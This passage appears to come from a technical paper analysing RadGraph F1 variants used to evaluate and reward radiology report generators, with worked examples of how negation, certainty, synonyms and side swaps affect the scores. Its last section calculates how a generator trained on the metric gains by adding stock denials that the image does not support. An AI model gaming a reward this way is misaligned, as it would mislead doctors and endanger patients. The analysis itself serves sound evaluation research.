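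\text{complete } (RG_{\overline{ER}})&: \quad (v_i,\ l_i,\ v_j,\ r_{ij}), \text{ or } (v_i,\ l_i) \text{ if } v_i \text{ has no relation}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v_i$ is the text of an entity and $l_i$ is its label. The flag $\epsilon_i$ is 1 if the entity has a relation and 0 if not. In the complete score, $v_j$ is the entity the relation points to and $r_{ij}$ is the relation's type.

An appendix to the paper works through a report that describes an increased opacity in the right lower lobe, infers an infection from it and denies a pneumothorax. The extractor's output has seven entities and five relations, which produce these tuples:

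| Entity | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right, ANAT-DP | right, ANAT-DP, 1 | right, ANAT-DP, lobe, modify |
| lower | lower, ANAT-DP | lower, ANAT-DP, 1 | lower, ANAT-DP, lobe, modify |
| lobe | lobe, ANAT-DP | lobe, ANAT-DP, 0 | lobe, ANAT-DP |
| increased | increased, OBS-DP | increased, OBS-DP, 1 | increased, OBS-DP, opacity, modify |
| opacity | opacity, OBS-DP | opacity, OBS-DP, 1 | opacity, OBS-DP, infection, suggestive of; and opacity, OBS-DP, lobe, located at |
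| infection | infection, OBS-DP | infection, OBS-DP, 0 | infection, OBS-DP |
| pneumothorax | pneumothorax, OBS-DA | pneumothorax, OBS-DA, 0 | pneumothorax, OBS-DA |

The simple and partial sets each have seven tuples. The complete set has eight, because "opacity" has two relations and gets a tuple for each. The paper prints the "located at" tuple without its target, "lobe". The definition requires a target, so the omission is probably a misprint.

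The example also shows that the partial score counts only outgoing relations. The definition sets the flag to 1 if an entity "has a relation", which could include incoming ones, but "lobe" gets a 0 even though three relations point to it. "Infection" also gets a 0. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), which uses all three scores in a reward, also describes the partial score as a check for outgoing relations. Someone who programmed the score from the written definition alone could count incoming relations too and get slightly different results.

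Suppose a generated report has the same seven entities and labels as the reference but lacks one relation, because it mentions the infection without inferring it from the opacity. The simple score is 1. The partial score is also 1, because "opacity" still has an outgoing relation to "lobe". The complete score is 14/15, or about 0.93, because the generated report has seven complete tuples, all of which match, and the reference has eight.

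The effect of a label error on the complete score depends on the direction of the relation, because a tuple includes the label of the entity where the relation starts but not that of the entity it points to. If the generated report calls the infection possible, "infection" is labeled OBS-U, but the tuple that links "opacity" to "infection" still matches because it contains the word "infection" without its label. Seven of eight tuples match, so the complete score is 0.875, slightly higher than the simple score of 6/7, or 0.86. If the opacity is uncertain instead, the simple score is still 0.86, but both tuples that start from "opacity" no longer match, so the complete score is 0.75.

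So the complete score does not always penalize a wrong label more than the other scores do. When "infection" is the target of a "suggestive of" relation, changing it to "possible infection" or "no infection" makes only one tuple fail to match, even though the diagnosis may be the most important word in the sentence.

### The average of an entity score and a relation score

Many papers use "RadGraph F1" for a different calculation, which Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023), in *MAIRA-1*, credit to Yu and colleagues, who published it as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2023. It computes one F1 for entities and another for relations, then takes the average:

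$$\text{RadGraph F1} = \frac{F_1^{\text{entities}} + F_1^{\text{relations}}}{2}$$

Two entities match if they have the same text and label. Two relations match if they have the same type and the same entities at both ends. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, gives the same rule and adds that a generator's overall result is the average over all pairs of reports.

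An entity includes its label, so a wrong label on either entity in a relation should also make the relation fail to match. In the appendix example with "possible infection", the entity F1 is 6/7, and the relation F1 is 4/5 because the link from "opacity" to "infection" no longer counts. The average of the two is about 0.83, compared with 0.875 under the complete score.

RadGraph F1 averages an entity score and a relation score, so relations get half the weight even when a report has few of them. If the only relation in a short report links "clear" to "lungs", that link determines half the score. A denial such as "no pneumothorax" often has no relation, in which case a mistake in its label affects only the entity score.

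The rule also doesn't cover reports without relations. If both reports read "No pneumothorax", the entity F1 is 1, but the relation F1 is 0/0. A program that counts 0/0 as 0 gives this perfect copy a score of 0.5. A program that counts it as 1 gives the copy a score of 1, but it also gives 0.5 to a generated report that reads "Pneumothorax", which reverses the finding. Full findings sections nearly always contain relations, so the choice matters mainly for one-line impressions.

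Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the averaged version differently in *RadEval*, a software package that collects report scores. They attribute this version to Jain and colleagues and write that it did not consider whether entities matched in text, type or shared relations. If it ignored labels, it could not penalise a reversed negation. But Hyland and colleagues, who computed the score with the code that Yu and colleagues released, state that both text and type must match. The review agrees with them, so their description is more credible.

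### What "partial" means

The names "simple", "partial" and "complete" come from the software. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Graph-Based Rewards*, the code repository for the 2022 paper, jbdel posted evaluation results of 0.371 for "radgraph_simple", 0.347 for "radgraph_partial" and 0.235 for "radgraph_complete". These equal the paper's figures for RG_E, RG_ER and RG_ER with a bar, respectively, which confirms the definition behind each name. The official software package for the RadGraph model of Jain and colleagues also credits its scoring function to the 2022 paper, and it lets the user choose among "reward levels", including one called "all".

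"Partial" refers only to relations: the score checks whether an entity has an outgoing relation, but not the relation's type or target. In every version, an entity with the right text and the wrong label counts as a mismatch, with no partial credit. When the reference label for "pneumothorax" is OBS-DA, the label OBS-U gets no credit, just like OBS-DP. By contrast, *RadSEM* (2026), a newer score that compares reports finding by finding, has explicit rules for contradictions and partial credit.

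A generated report that reverses a negation can still score well above zero, because the neighbouring anatomy words and the rest of the report match.

### One reversed phrase under each version

Suppose the whole reference is "no pleural effusion" and the whole generated report is "pleural effusion". Each has two entities and a "located at" relation from "effusion" to "pleural". "Pleural" is ANAT-DP in both, but "effusion" is OBS-DA in the reference and OBS-DP in the generated report.

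| Version | What matches | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | pleural, ANAT-DP | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.5 |
| Partial | pleural, ANAT-DP, 0 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.5 |
| Complete | pleural, ANAT-DP | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.5 |
| Average of entities and relations | pleural among the entities; no relation | (0.5 + 0) / 2 | 0.25 |

The three set-based scores agree because the relation starts at "effusion". In the complete score, the relation and the wrong label are in the same tuple, so the error makes only one of the two tuples fail to match. The averaged version counts the error twice, once when "effusion" fails to match as an entity and again when the relation fails to match because one of its ends has the wrong label.

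The figure of 0.25 assumes that the code matches a relation only when the entities at both ends match, as the published rule requires. If the code compared only the words of those entities, the relation would match, its F1 would be 1 and the average would be 0.75. A generated report that reverses the radiologist's only statement would then score higher under the averaged version than under any of the others. The difference is large enough to justify testing the code on this phrase before using the averaged version as a reward.

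Fact_ENT would give the generated phrase a perfect score, since both words match, and fact_ENTNLI would give it zero if the NLI model recognised the contradiction. Label matching gives 0.5 entirely because "pleural" matches, although that word doesn't indicate whether there is fluid around the lung. Without an anatomy word, as in "no pneumothorax" against "pneumothorax", the same error means nothing matches and all three set-based scores are 0.

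### Repeated entities

A set contains each item only once, so the simple score counts an entity once even if a report mentions it several times with the same label. A generator that denies pneumothorax twice gets the same score as one that denies it once. The partial score counts a repeated entity again only if one mention has an outgoing relation and another has none. The complete score counts it again for each different relation.

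The definition of the averaged version is less clear about repeated mentions. The review describes it as a count of matching nodes, and each mention of "effusion" could be its own node in a report's graph. A program that counts nodes would give repeated statements more weight than one that removes duplicates first. The rule also does not specify how to match two mentions in one report with a single mention in the other.

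An entity with two different labels counts twice. Delbrouck and colleagues show a generated report that describes a small right pleural effusion and, in the next sentence, denies any pleural effusion. Its set contains "effusion" as both OBS-DP and OBS-DA. The reference describes an effusion, so the OBS-DP item can match. No version of the score checks whether a report contradicts itself, so the denial only adds one unmatched item to the total.

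Sets can also hide a serious error. Compare these two reports:

- "Right pleural effusion. No left pleural effusion."
- "Left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion."

One report describes pleural fluid on the right and none on the left, and the other describes the reverse. But both simple sets contain "right", "left" and "pleural" as ANAT-DP, and "effusion" once as OBS-DP and once as OBS-DA, so the sets are identical and the simple score is 1.

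Checking relations does not necessarily help. If the extractor links "right" and "left" to "pleural", as it links "right" to "lobe" in the appendix example, and links each "effusion" to "pleural", all the relations have the same words and labels in both reports. The partial and complete scores are then also 1, and so is the averaged version if it identifies entities by text and label. The extractor's graph distinguishes the two mentions of "pleural", but the tuples keep only the word, so they don't show which polarity belongs to which side.

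An NLI model might catch this error because it processes "Left pleural effusion" as a whole sentence. It would do so only if the similarity measure paired that sentence with "No left pleural effusion", or if the model did not infer a left effusion from a right one and "left" lost its credit. The second condition would probably not be met under fact_ENTNLI, because a neutral result still gives credit for words that occur in both reports.

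### Why published scores may not be comparable

The same label can refer to any of these calculations. *RadPhi-3* (2024), a report on small language models for radiology, credits its "F1-RadGraph" to Jain and colleagues but computes it with the package's partial setting. Chen and colleagues also use the partial definition, on a scale from 0 to 100, and call it the RadGraph score. In *MAIRA-1*, Hyland and colleagues use "RadGraph F1" to mean the averaged version. They report the partial score separately, using different software, so that readers can compare their generator with earlier ones.

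*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses the mean of the simple, partial and complete scores as its reward. For the reversed pleural effusion, all three scores are 0.5, so the reward is also 0.5. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies the standard matching procedure only to the part of the graph that concerns left and right, and reports the result as a laterality-specific RadGraph F1.

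Descriptions of the same version can differ. According to *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025), the partial score evaluates an entity's text and type "provided the entity participates in at least one valid relation". Under the 2022 definition, an entity without a relation still counts, with a flag of 0. The difference matters for negation because "pneumothorax" in "no pneumothorax" often has no relation. A program that followed the 2025 description would then leave that denial out of the score, whether or not the generator got it right.

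The choice of version has a large effect on the score. Xu and colleagues scored several generators with what appear to be the simple, partial and complete versions. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, scored 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR findings. A reader comparing one paper's simple score with another's complete score could mistake this gap of more than nine points for a difference between generators.

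The version can also change which generator scores higher. On the 74 findings sections in the CheXpert Plus validation set, the smaller of two Libra models scored higher than the larger one on the first measure (18.6 against 17.9), lower on the second (15.9 against 16.2) and the same on the third (11.0). Differences this small on 74 reports may be noise, but researchers often rank generators by similar margins.

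Two papers that use the same version may still score different parts of the report. Delbrouck and colleagues trained one generator to write findings and another to write impressions, both with the partial score as reward. On MIMIC-CXR, the partial score was 34.7 for findings and 27.7 for impressions, and the simple score was 37.1 and 30.3. For this reason, Hyland and colleagues warn that results for different sections are not comparable. Changing the extractor can also change the score of the same report text.

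## What a wrong negation or a wrong degree of certainty costs

The simple score, as Delbrouck and colleagues defined it, is the F1 over pairs of entity text and label. The scores below are calculated from that definition, assuming that the extractor labels every word correctly, except where a named source measured them. Reversing a diagnosis can reduce the score to zero when the phrase stands alone, but in a full report it lowers the score by about three points out of 100, the same as a harmless change of adjective.

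### A reversed denial on its own

Take a generated report that copies a one-phrase reference but drops the word "no". The anatomy words still match, but the observations don't, because their label changes from OBS-DA (definitely absent) to OBS-DP (definitely present). If the phrase has $a$ anatomy words and $b$ observation words, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{(a+b)+(a+b)} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

| Reference | Generated | Entities that match | Score |
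|---|---|---|---|
| no pneumothorax | pneumothorax | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| no focal consolidation | focal consolidation | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| no overt pulmonary edema | overt pulmonary edema | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| no pleural effusion | pleural effusion | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| no consolidation in the right lower lobe | consolidation in the right lower lobe | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

For the effusion pair, Xu and colleagues measured 0.50 with their software, as the rule predicts.

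These scores have little to do with how dangerous an error is. The more precisely a radiologist locates an absent finding, the less reversing the negation lowers the score, because the anatomy words match whether the finding is present or absent. Reversing "no pneumothorax" scores 0 because the phrase contains no anatomy word. Reversing "no right pneumothorax" scores 0.5, although the error is just as dangerous for the patient. Reversing "no consolidation" also scores 0, but reversing "no right lower lobe consolidation" scores 0.75 because "right", "lower" and "lobe" still match.

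### The same error in a full report

The 500 reports that radiologists annotated for Jain and colleagues contain 14,579 entities, about 29 per report. Suppose that a reference has 29 distinct entities and that a generated report reproduces all of them apart from one error:

| Error | Calculation | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: "pneumothorax" for "no pneumothorax" | 2 × 28 / (29 + 29) | 0.966 | 0.034 |
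| Synonym: "tiny" for "small" | 2 × 28 / (29 + 29) | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| Omission: no mention of pneumothorax | 2 × 28 / (28 + 29) | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Addition: a one-word finding that the reference lacks | 2 × 29 / (30 + 29) | 0.983 | 0.017 |

A flip lowers the score by almost exactly as much as an omission plus an addition. Two items match only if they are identical, so "pneumothorax" as OBS-DP matches "pneumothorax" as OBS-DA no better than it matches "fracture". A flip therefore leaves one reference item missing and adds one unwanted item. With $N$ entities, the flip loses $1/N$, while the omission and the addition lose $1/(2N-1)$ and $1/(2N+1)$, which add up to nearly the same amount. There is no extra penalty for contradicting the radiologist. *RadSEM* works similarly. It forbids matches between contradictory statements, so each contradiction leaves one unmatched statement on each side.

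The loss shrinks as the report grows. For the same false pneumothorax, the loss is 0.2 in a report with 5 entities, 0.1 in one with 10 and 0.02 in one with 50. A radiologist who describes a feeding tube's position in more detail therefore reduces the penalty for getting the pneumothorax wrong.

The figure of 29 probably understates the loss somewhat because it includes every mention, while the simple score counts a repeated entity once. It also covers the findings and the impression together, and most generators write only one. If a section has 20 distinct entities, one flip lowers the score by 0.05.

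Repetition can also halve the penalty. If a reference report contains two statements that there is no pneumothorax and the generated report reverses only one of them, the other still matches the reference's OBS-DA item. The false statement counts only as an addition and lowers the score by 0.017, even though the generated report contradicts itself.

A loss of 0.034 is small. The extractor's overall F1 on MIMIC-CXR entities is 0.94, which, read loosely as accuracy, means it gets nearly two of every 29 entities wrong. When two reports word the same findings differently, extraction errors can therefore move the score more than a reversed diagnosis does. If a generator reverses "no pneumothorax" in one report out of ten, its average score over a test set drops by about 0.003, or a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Earlier comparisons between generators have been decided by gaps of less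 than a point.

The version that averages an entity score and a relation score penalizes these errors differently. Jain and colleagues' reports have about 22 relations each. Reversing "no pleural effusion" makes one entity and one relation wrong, so the score falls to the average of 28/29 and 21/22, which is 0.960. "No pneumothorax" often has no relation, so reversing it leaves the relation score at 1 and the average at 0.983. A false effusion then lowers the score more than twice as much as a false pneumothorax, though a pneumothorax is often more urgent.

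### Synonyms, sizes and sides

Replacing any one word with another lowers the score by the same 0.034, provided that neither word occurs elsewhere in the report with the same label. Replacing "small" with "tiny" therefore lowers it as much as replacing "small" with "large" or "right" with "left".

Radiologists don't regard these errors as equally serious. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score in which a large language model lists the errors in a report and weights them by severity, following guidelines drawn up with cardiothoracic radiologists. Under those guidelines, confusing "small" with "large" is significant because it changes how urgent the finding is, while confusing "small" with "tiny" is negligible. Naming the wrong lung is also significant, but writing "apical" for "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. RadGraph F1 doesn't distinguish the significant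 error from the negligible one in either case.

Natural errors often change more than one entity. If the radiologist wrote "small pleural effusion" and the generated report reads "no pleural effusion", the label on "effusion" is wrong and "small" is missing. In the 29-entity report, the score is then 2 × 27 / (28 + 29), or 0.947. This error lowers the score about 1.5 times as much as a wrong label alone, but only because the radiologist described the effusion's size.

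Harmless rewording can lower the score just as much. "Heart enlargement" has two entities and "cardiomegaly" has one, and none of them match, so replacing one term with the other also lowers the score to 0.947. For these same two changes, BLEU, the word-counting score, penalised the synonym about twice as heavily as the reversed pneumothorax finding. RadGraph F1 narrows the gap but still penalises the synonym one and a half times as heavily.

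An example in the documentation for Xu and colleagues' package shows how much rewording can lower the score. The reference reports mild cardiomegaly, small bilateral pleural effusions and basilar atelectasis. The candidate reports a mildly enlarged cardiac silhouette, small pleural effusions and dependent bibasilar atelectasis. The documentation gives an average simple score of 0.72 across this pair and a second pair whose texts are identical. The identical pair must score 1, so the first pair scores 0.44. Counting by hand gives the same result. Four entities match ("small", "pleural", "effusions" and "atelectasis"), and the two reports contain 8 and 10 entities, so the score is twice the 4 matches divided by 18, or 0.44. The candidate preserves nearly all of the meaning but scores lower than "pleural effusion" does against "no pleural effusion".

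Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, tested this weakness on a larger scale. They had a language model rewrite 847 reports twice, once using synonyms to keep the meaning and once reversing it. A good score should rank the synonymous version higher. RadGraph F1 did so for 46.3% of the reports, slightly worse than chance, and BLEU did so for 11.9%.

The test puts RadGraph at a disadvantage because the reports cover nine kinds of imaging and the original extractor was trained only on chest X-rays. If it misses the key terms in both versions, they can tie, which presumably counts as a failure. The result is still roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. One synonym lowers the score as much as one flip, so the ranking of the two rewrites depends mostly on how many words each of them changed.

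### Errors in a report that is already poor

The near-equality of omissions and additions holds only when the rest of the report is right. Real generated reports are far from that: the best simple score that Delbrouck and colleagues obtained on MIMIC-CXR findings was 0.371. Let $F$ be the score before the error and $S$ the total number of entities in the two sets. The losses are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
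\text{flip or synonym:}&\quad \frac{2}{S}\\
\text{omission of a matching entity:}&\quad \frac{2-F}{S-1}\\
\text{addition of an unmatched entity:}&\quad \frac{F}{S+1}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose both reports have 29 entities and 11 match, so that $F$ is 22/58, or 0.379. Flipping a correct entity still lowers $F$ by 0.034. Dropping one lowers it by 0.028, compared with 0.018 in the nearly perfect report. Adding a false entity lowers it by only 0.006, instead of 0.017, because precision is already low and one more wrong entity on top of eighteen hardly changes it.

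At this level of quality, inventing a pneumothorax lowers the score less than a quarter as much as leaving out a correct "small". The drop also depends on what the generator would have written otherwise. If the reference denies pneumothorax, adding a false "pneumothorax" to a report that doesn't mention it lowers the score by 0.006. The drop is 0.034 only if the false finding replaces a correct denial.

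### Three labels at equal distances

The rule handles certainty in the same all-or-nothing way. Suppose that 28 other entities match in both reports and that the two differ at most in what they convey about pneumonia. The simple score then depends on the combination as follows:

| | Generated: "pneumonia" | Generated: "no pneumonia" | Generated: "possible pneumonia" | Generated: no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
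| **Reference: "pneumonia"** | 1 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| **Reference: "no pneumonia"** | 0.966 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| **Reference: "possible pneumonia"** | 0.966 | 0.966 | 1 | 0.982 |
| **Reference: no mention** | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1 |

Every mismatch between two labels gets the same score, so "uncertain" is no closer to "present" than "absent" is. When the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", a generated report loses as much for asserting pneumonia as for ruling it out, and only about half as much for not mentioning it.

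That order is hard to defend from the point of view of the doctor reading the report. "Pneumonia" overstates what the radiologist saw, but it directs attention to the right problem. "No pneumonia" gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. Omitting pneumonia gets the best score of the three, but the omission is ambiguous. Although many doctors don't take it as a denial, it doesn't convey the radiologist's suspicion.

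All three errors occur in practice. With the generator that Delbrouck and colleagues trained on the partial score, 30% of the words labelled uncertain in the reference reports were labelled present or absent in the generated ones. The rest were missing from the generated reports, which lowers the score less than a wrong label does.

The penalty also does not consistently reflect how much the meaning changes. Replacing "pneumonia is likely" with "pneumonia cannot be excluded" incurs no penalty, because both should be labelled OBS-U (uncertain). Replacing "pneumonia is likely" with "pneumonia" changes the meaning less but counts as a full mismatch.

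### Whether a hedge should count as a near miss

An alternative is to set absent to 0, uncertain to 0.5 and present to 1, and to give credit equal to 1 minus the distance between the two labels. Swapping present and absent would still count as no match, but a hedge in place of a firm statement, or the reverse, would count as half a match. In the 29-entity report, one such half match would give a score of 2 × 28.5 / 58, or 0.983, almost the same as leaving the finding out.

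One argument for the scale is that even experts disagree about whether to label a finding present or uncertain. Jain and colleagues found that this choice was one of five recurring causes of disagreement among their annotators. The extractor is also least reliable on uncertain observations. With equal distances between labels, every such labelling error counts as a full mismatch, whereas half credit would halve the penalty.

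Two newer scores take a similar view. *RadSEM* counts words of uncertainty among the details of an abnormal finding, along with its size and severity. A pair of statements that agree on the finding and its location keeps half or three quarters of its credit when the details differ. Baharoon and colleagues likewise class a wrong degree of certainty as an error in a matched finding. By their formula, if the reference contains a single finding of weight $w$ and the generated report gets its certainty significantly wrong, the score is

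$$\frac{w}{w + 0.5}$$

An urgent finding has a weight of 1 and therefore scores 0.67, while one that needs action but not immediately has a weight of 0.5 and scores 0.5. If the error would not affect treatment, the score stays at 1. If the generated report denies the finding or leaves it out, the score is 0. Asserting a pneumonia that the radiologist thought possible would therefore score higher than denying it or leaving it out, the reverse of their order under RadGraph F1.

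However, half credit would be too little for some phrases and too much for others, because "likely" is close to an assertion and "cannot be excluded" is close to a denial.

Wrongly calling a finding uncertain also has different consequences depending on whether the finding is present. "Possible pneumothorax" may lead to another scan that the patient did not need if the radiologist saw no pneumothorax, and may delay treatment if the radiologist saw one. A symmetrical scale gives both errors half credit. This would also reward vagueness, since a report that called every finding possible would get at least some credit for each finding the reference mentioned, whether or not the finding was present.

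Partial credit can also go too far. In Zhao and colleagues' score, two entities with the same name but different types keep part of their similarity, which is multiplied by a penalty factor fitted to human ratings. The types separate "abnormality" from "non-abnormality" and "disease" from "non-disease", but there is no type for an uncertain finding. "Pleural effusion" therefore gets reduced credit instead of none when one report asserts it and the other denies it. The score still ranked the synonymous rewrite first for 67.0% of the 847 reports, well ahead of RadGraph F1, because it also recognises synonyms and the ranking depends on the gap between the penalty for a synonym and the penalty for a negation.

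Treating a wrong label as a near miss seems most justified when the confusion is between "present" and "uncertain", because annotators also confuse these labels and both wordings lead the doctor to consider the disease. The case is weaker for "uncertain" and "absent", where the difference may determine whether anyone follows up.

### True statements that cost as much as false ones

The reference report contains only what one radiologist chose to write, and the score penalises departures from it whether or not they are true. Suppose the lungs show no pneumothorax, and the radiologist was not asked about it and did not mention it. A generated report that adds the true statement "no pneumothorax" scores 58/59, or 0.983, and so does one that adds the false finding "pneumothorax".

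A longer denial lowers the score more than the false pneumothorax does. If no other phrase in the reference contains "pleural", a true "no pleural effusion" adds two unmatched entities and lowers the score to 58/60, or 0.967. "No acute interval change" adds three and lowers it to 58/61, or 0.951. That loss is nearly three times the loss from the false pneumothorax.

Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings from their score because whether a report mentions them depends on the radiologist's style. *RadSEM* includes them at a low weight, with 0.9 of the score for abnormal findings and 0.1 for normal ones. If a generated report matches the reference on five abnormal and five normal statements, then by the published formula, adding one unsupported denial lowers the score from 1 to 0.991. Adding one invented abnormality instead lowers it to 0.918, a loss nine times as large.

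Baharoon and colleagues also built a set of 30 test cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed on the ranking of the candidate reports. RadGraph F1 matched the radiologists' ranking in 5 of the 30 cases, and in none of the three about normal findings. The set is small, and the team that wrote it was also promoting its own score, but the failures on normal findings are to be expected from how RadGraph F1 is calculated.

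A second problem arises when the two reports word a normal finding differently. If the radiologist wrote "lungs are clear", a generated report that reads "no consolidation" is correct, but it scores 0 because the two phrases share no entity. The false statement "consolidation in the lungs" scores 0.5 because "lungs" matches. The 29-entity report scores 0.947 with the true statement and 0.966 with the false one.

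When the reference is "the heart size is normal", the false statement "the heart size is mildly enlarged" scores 4/7, or 0.57, because it matches on "heart" and "size". The true statement "no cardiomegaly" scores 0.

This is a known feature of the labels, and other RadGraph users have had to work around it. *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (2024) describes a program that identifies diseases from RadGraph's output. Because RadGraph labels "normal" in "normal heart size" as a present observation, the program needs extra hand-written rules, which the simple score lacks, to recognise the phrase as a denial of cardiomegaly.

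### Swapped sides

Exchanging "right" and "left" in "right pleural effusion, no left pleural effusion" leaves the simple score at 1. A smaller error lowers the score. If the reference reads only "right pleural effusion" and the generated report reads "left pleural effusion", two of three entities match and the score is 0.67. If the generated report adds a second false statement, that there is no effusion on the right, three of its five entities match the reference's three, and the score rises to 2 × 3 / (3 + 5), or 0.75.

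Whether the complete score catches the exchange of sides depends on how the extractor parses the sentence. It can miss the exchange if both effusions link to "pleural". In "right effusion, no left effusion", which lacks that word, the only anatomy words available are the sides themselves. RadGraph allows an observation to connect to an anatomy word only through "located at", so each "effusion" would link directly to its side. The complete sets would then be:

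- Reference: "right"; "left"; present effusion located at "right"; absent effusion located at "left".
- Generated: "right"; "left"; present effusion located at "left"; absent effusion located at "right".

Leaving out the word "pleural", which adds almost nothing for a human reader, lowers the complete score from 1 to 0.5 because only two of the four items match. The simple and partial scores are still 1.

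Even radiologists parse such phrases differently. Jain and colleagues give "right greater than left pleural effusions" as an example of a phrase with no single correct annotation under their scheme. *RadSEM* avoids the problem by first rewriting each report as separate statements about the right and left sides. Under its rules, the swapped report contradicts the reference on both sides, so no statements match and the score is 0.

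## What the reward encourages a generator to write

A generator writes its report without access to the radiologist's, so the statements that training favours depend on how likely each one is to match, how much a match raises the score and how much a mismatch lowers it. The incentives below are calculated from the definition of the simple score, not measured in experiments.

### The break-even probability

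Suppose a generated report has $m$ matches and the two reports have $S$ entities in total, so the current score is $F = 2m/S$. The generator could add one more entity, which has probability $p$ of matching the reference. The total rises to $S+1$ either way, and the expected number of matches rises to $m+p$. The addition raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{S+1} > \frac{2m}{S} \iff pS > m \iff p > \frac{F}{2}$$

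The expected change in the score is $(2p-F)/(S+1)$.

The best generator that Delbrouck and colleagues trained scored about 0.35 on the partial score. At that score, the break-even probability is 0.175, so a statement that matches only one time in five still raises the expected score. A match raises the score nearly five times as much as a mismatch lowers it, a ratio of $2-F$ to $F$.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the same result for programs that attach labels to items. If its probabilities are accurate, a program gets the highest F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. A report's current score is the best achievable once no addition or deletion would raise it. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5.

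The threshold also depends on the rest of the batch, which for a radiology finding is the rest of the report. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 should be labeled positive if it is the most likely item in the batch, but not if the batch has many items with a probability of 0.5, which put the threshold at about 1/3. Adding "pneumothorax" with a match probability of 0.15 raises the expected score of a report that scores 0.25 and lowers that of a report that scores 0.40. The generator therefore needs less evidence to assert a pneumothorax when it has described the heart and the feeding tube poorly.

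Generators add phrases more often than single words. Adding a phrase with $k$ new entities, of which $\mu$ match on average, raises the expected reward if $\mu/k$ exceeds $F/2$. An anatomy word that is likely to match can therefore offset an observation that is unlikely to match. Suppose "pleural" has a 60% chance of matching and "effusion", labelled present, has a 10% chance. The average is 0.35, twice the break-even value, so adding "pleural effusion" raises the expected reward, although adding "effusion" alone would not. "Pleural" contributes equally to "no pleural effusion", so it favours mentioning effusions but not either polarity. If "pleural" already occurs elsewhere in the generated report, the set already contains it and repeating it contributes nothing.

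The same rule applies to the partial score, with that score's tuples in place of entities. The complete score's tuples contain more detail, so each is less likely to match.

### Common denials pay without evidence from the image

The labelling programs found pneumothorax denied in about 18.6% of MIMIC-CXR studies and for 25.2% of CheXpert Plus images. Both shares are above 0.175, so adding "no pneumothorax" to every report would slightly raise the expected score of a generator that scored 0.35 and ignored the image. The programs found pneumothorax asserted in 4.1% of the studies and for 8.7% of the images, so asserting it in every report would lower the score, and the generator would need support from the image to gain from asserting it.

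These shares are only a rough guide to match probabilities, because the programs label conditions and RadGraph F1 compares words. The generator that Delbrouck and colleagues had trained only to imitate reports, before they applied the reward, gives a more direct estimate. Of the words it wrote with the label OBS-DA (definitely absent), 29.8% matched the reference. Its partial score was 0.202, which puts the break-even probability at 0.101. The match rate for its denials was almost three times that.

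Denying a finding can raise the expected score even when the image suggests disease. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the indication mentions pneumothorax, 42.7% of the reports that do not call it present or uncertain explicitly deny it. Let $q$ be the probability, judged from the image, that the radiologist reported a pneumothorax. The denial then matches with probability $0.427(1-q)$. Until $q$ reaches 0.59, this stays above 0.175 and "no pneumothorax" has a higher expected score than silence, although a pneumothorax may be more likely than not. Asserting a pneumothorax has a higher expected score still once $q$ passes about 0.30, so from there to 0.59 the reward favours the denial only over leaving the question open.

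When the indication does not mention pneumothorax, only 9.1% of reports explicitly deny it, and adding a denial lowers the expected score even if the lungs are plainly normal. If a generator receives the image without the indication, its input does not show whether pneumothorax was mentioned, so the reward favors the wording that scores best on average across both cases.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where a classifier has no information and gives every item the same probability, it maximizes expected F1 by labelling every item positive, however rare positives are. Similarly, a report generator that cannot tell which of ten equally likely stock denials the radiologist chose would maximize expected F1 by writing all ten.

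Other rewards have the same weakness. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) describes training a model to write checklists that a second model uses to judge whether a sentence is right for an image. On a matched pair of images that need opposite verdicts, a checklist that is the same for both still earns half the reward, though it cannot distinguish them. RadGraph F1 scores each report alone, so a denial that matches the reference report gets the same credit whether the generator based it on the image or would have written it for any image.

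### Hedges rarely pay

The same rule applies to "possible pneumonia". The hedge raises the expected score only if the radiologist is likely enough to have hedged on that same word. Even for pneumonia, the uncertain label occurs in only about 8% of MIMIC-CXR studies and CheXpert Plus images. At a score of 0.35, the evidence in the image would have to more than double that probability before the hedge stopped lowering the expected score.

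Extraction errors make hedging worthwhile in even fewer cases. A rough estimate from the extractor's accuracy is that it labels a hedge in new wording correctly in both reports only about half the time. Hedging on "pneumonia" would then be worthwhile for the generator only if the probability that the radiologist also hedged were at least about 0.36.

A hedge also has to compete with the other things the generator could write. Suppose that, for images like a given one, radiologists assert pneumonia in 45% of reports, hedge in 30%, deny it in 15% and don't mention it in 10%. With a current score of 0.35 and 58 entities in the two reports together, the expected changes are:

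| Addition | Match probability | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 0.45 | +0.0093 |
| "possible pneumonia" | 0.30 | +0.0042 |
| "no pneumonia" | 0.15 | −0.0008 |
| no mention | – | 0 |

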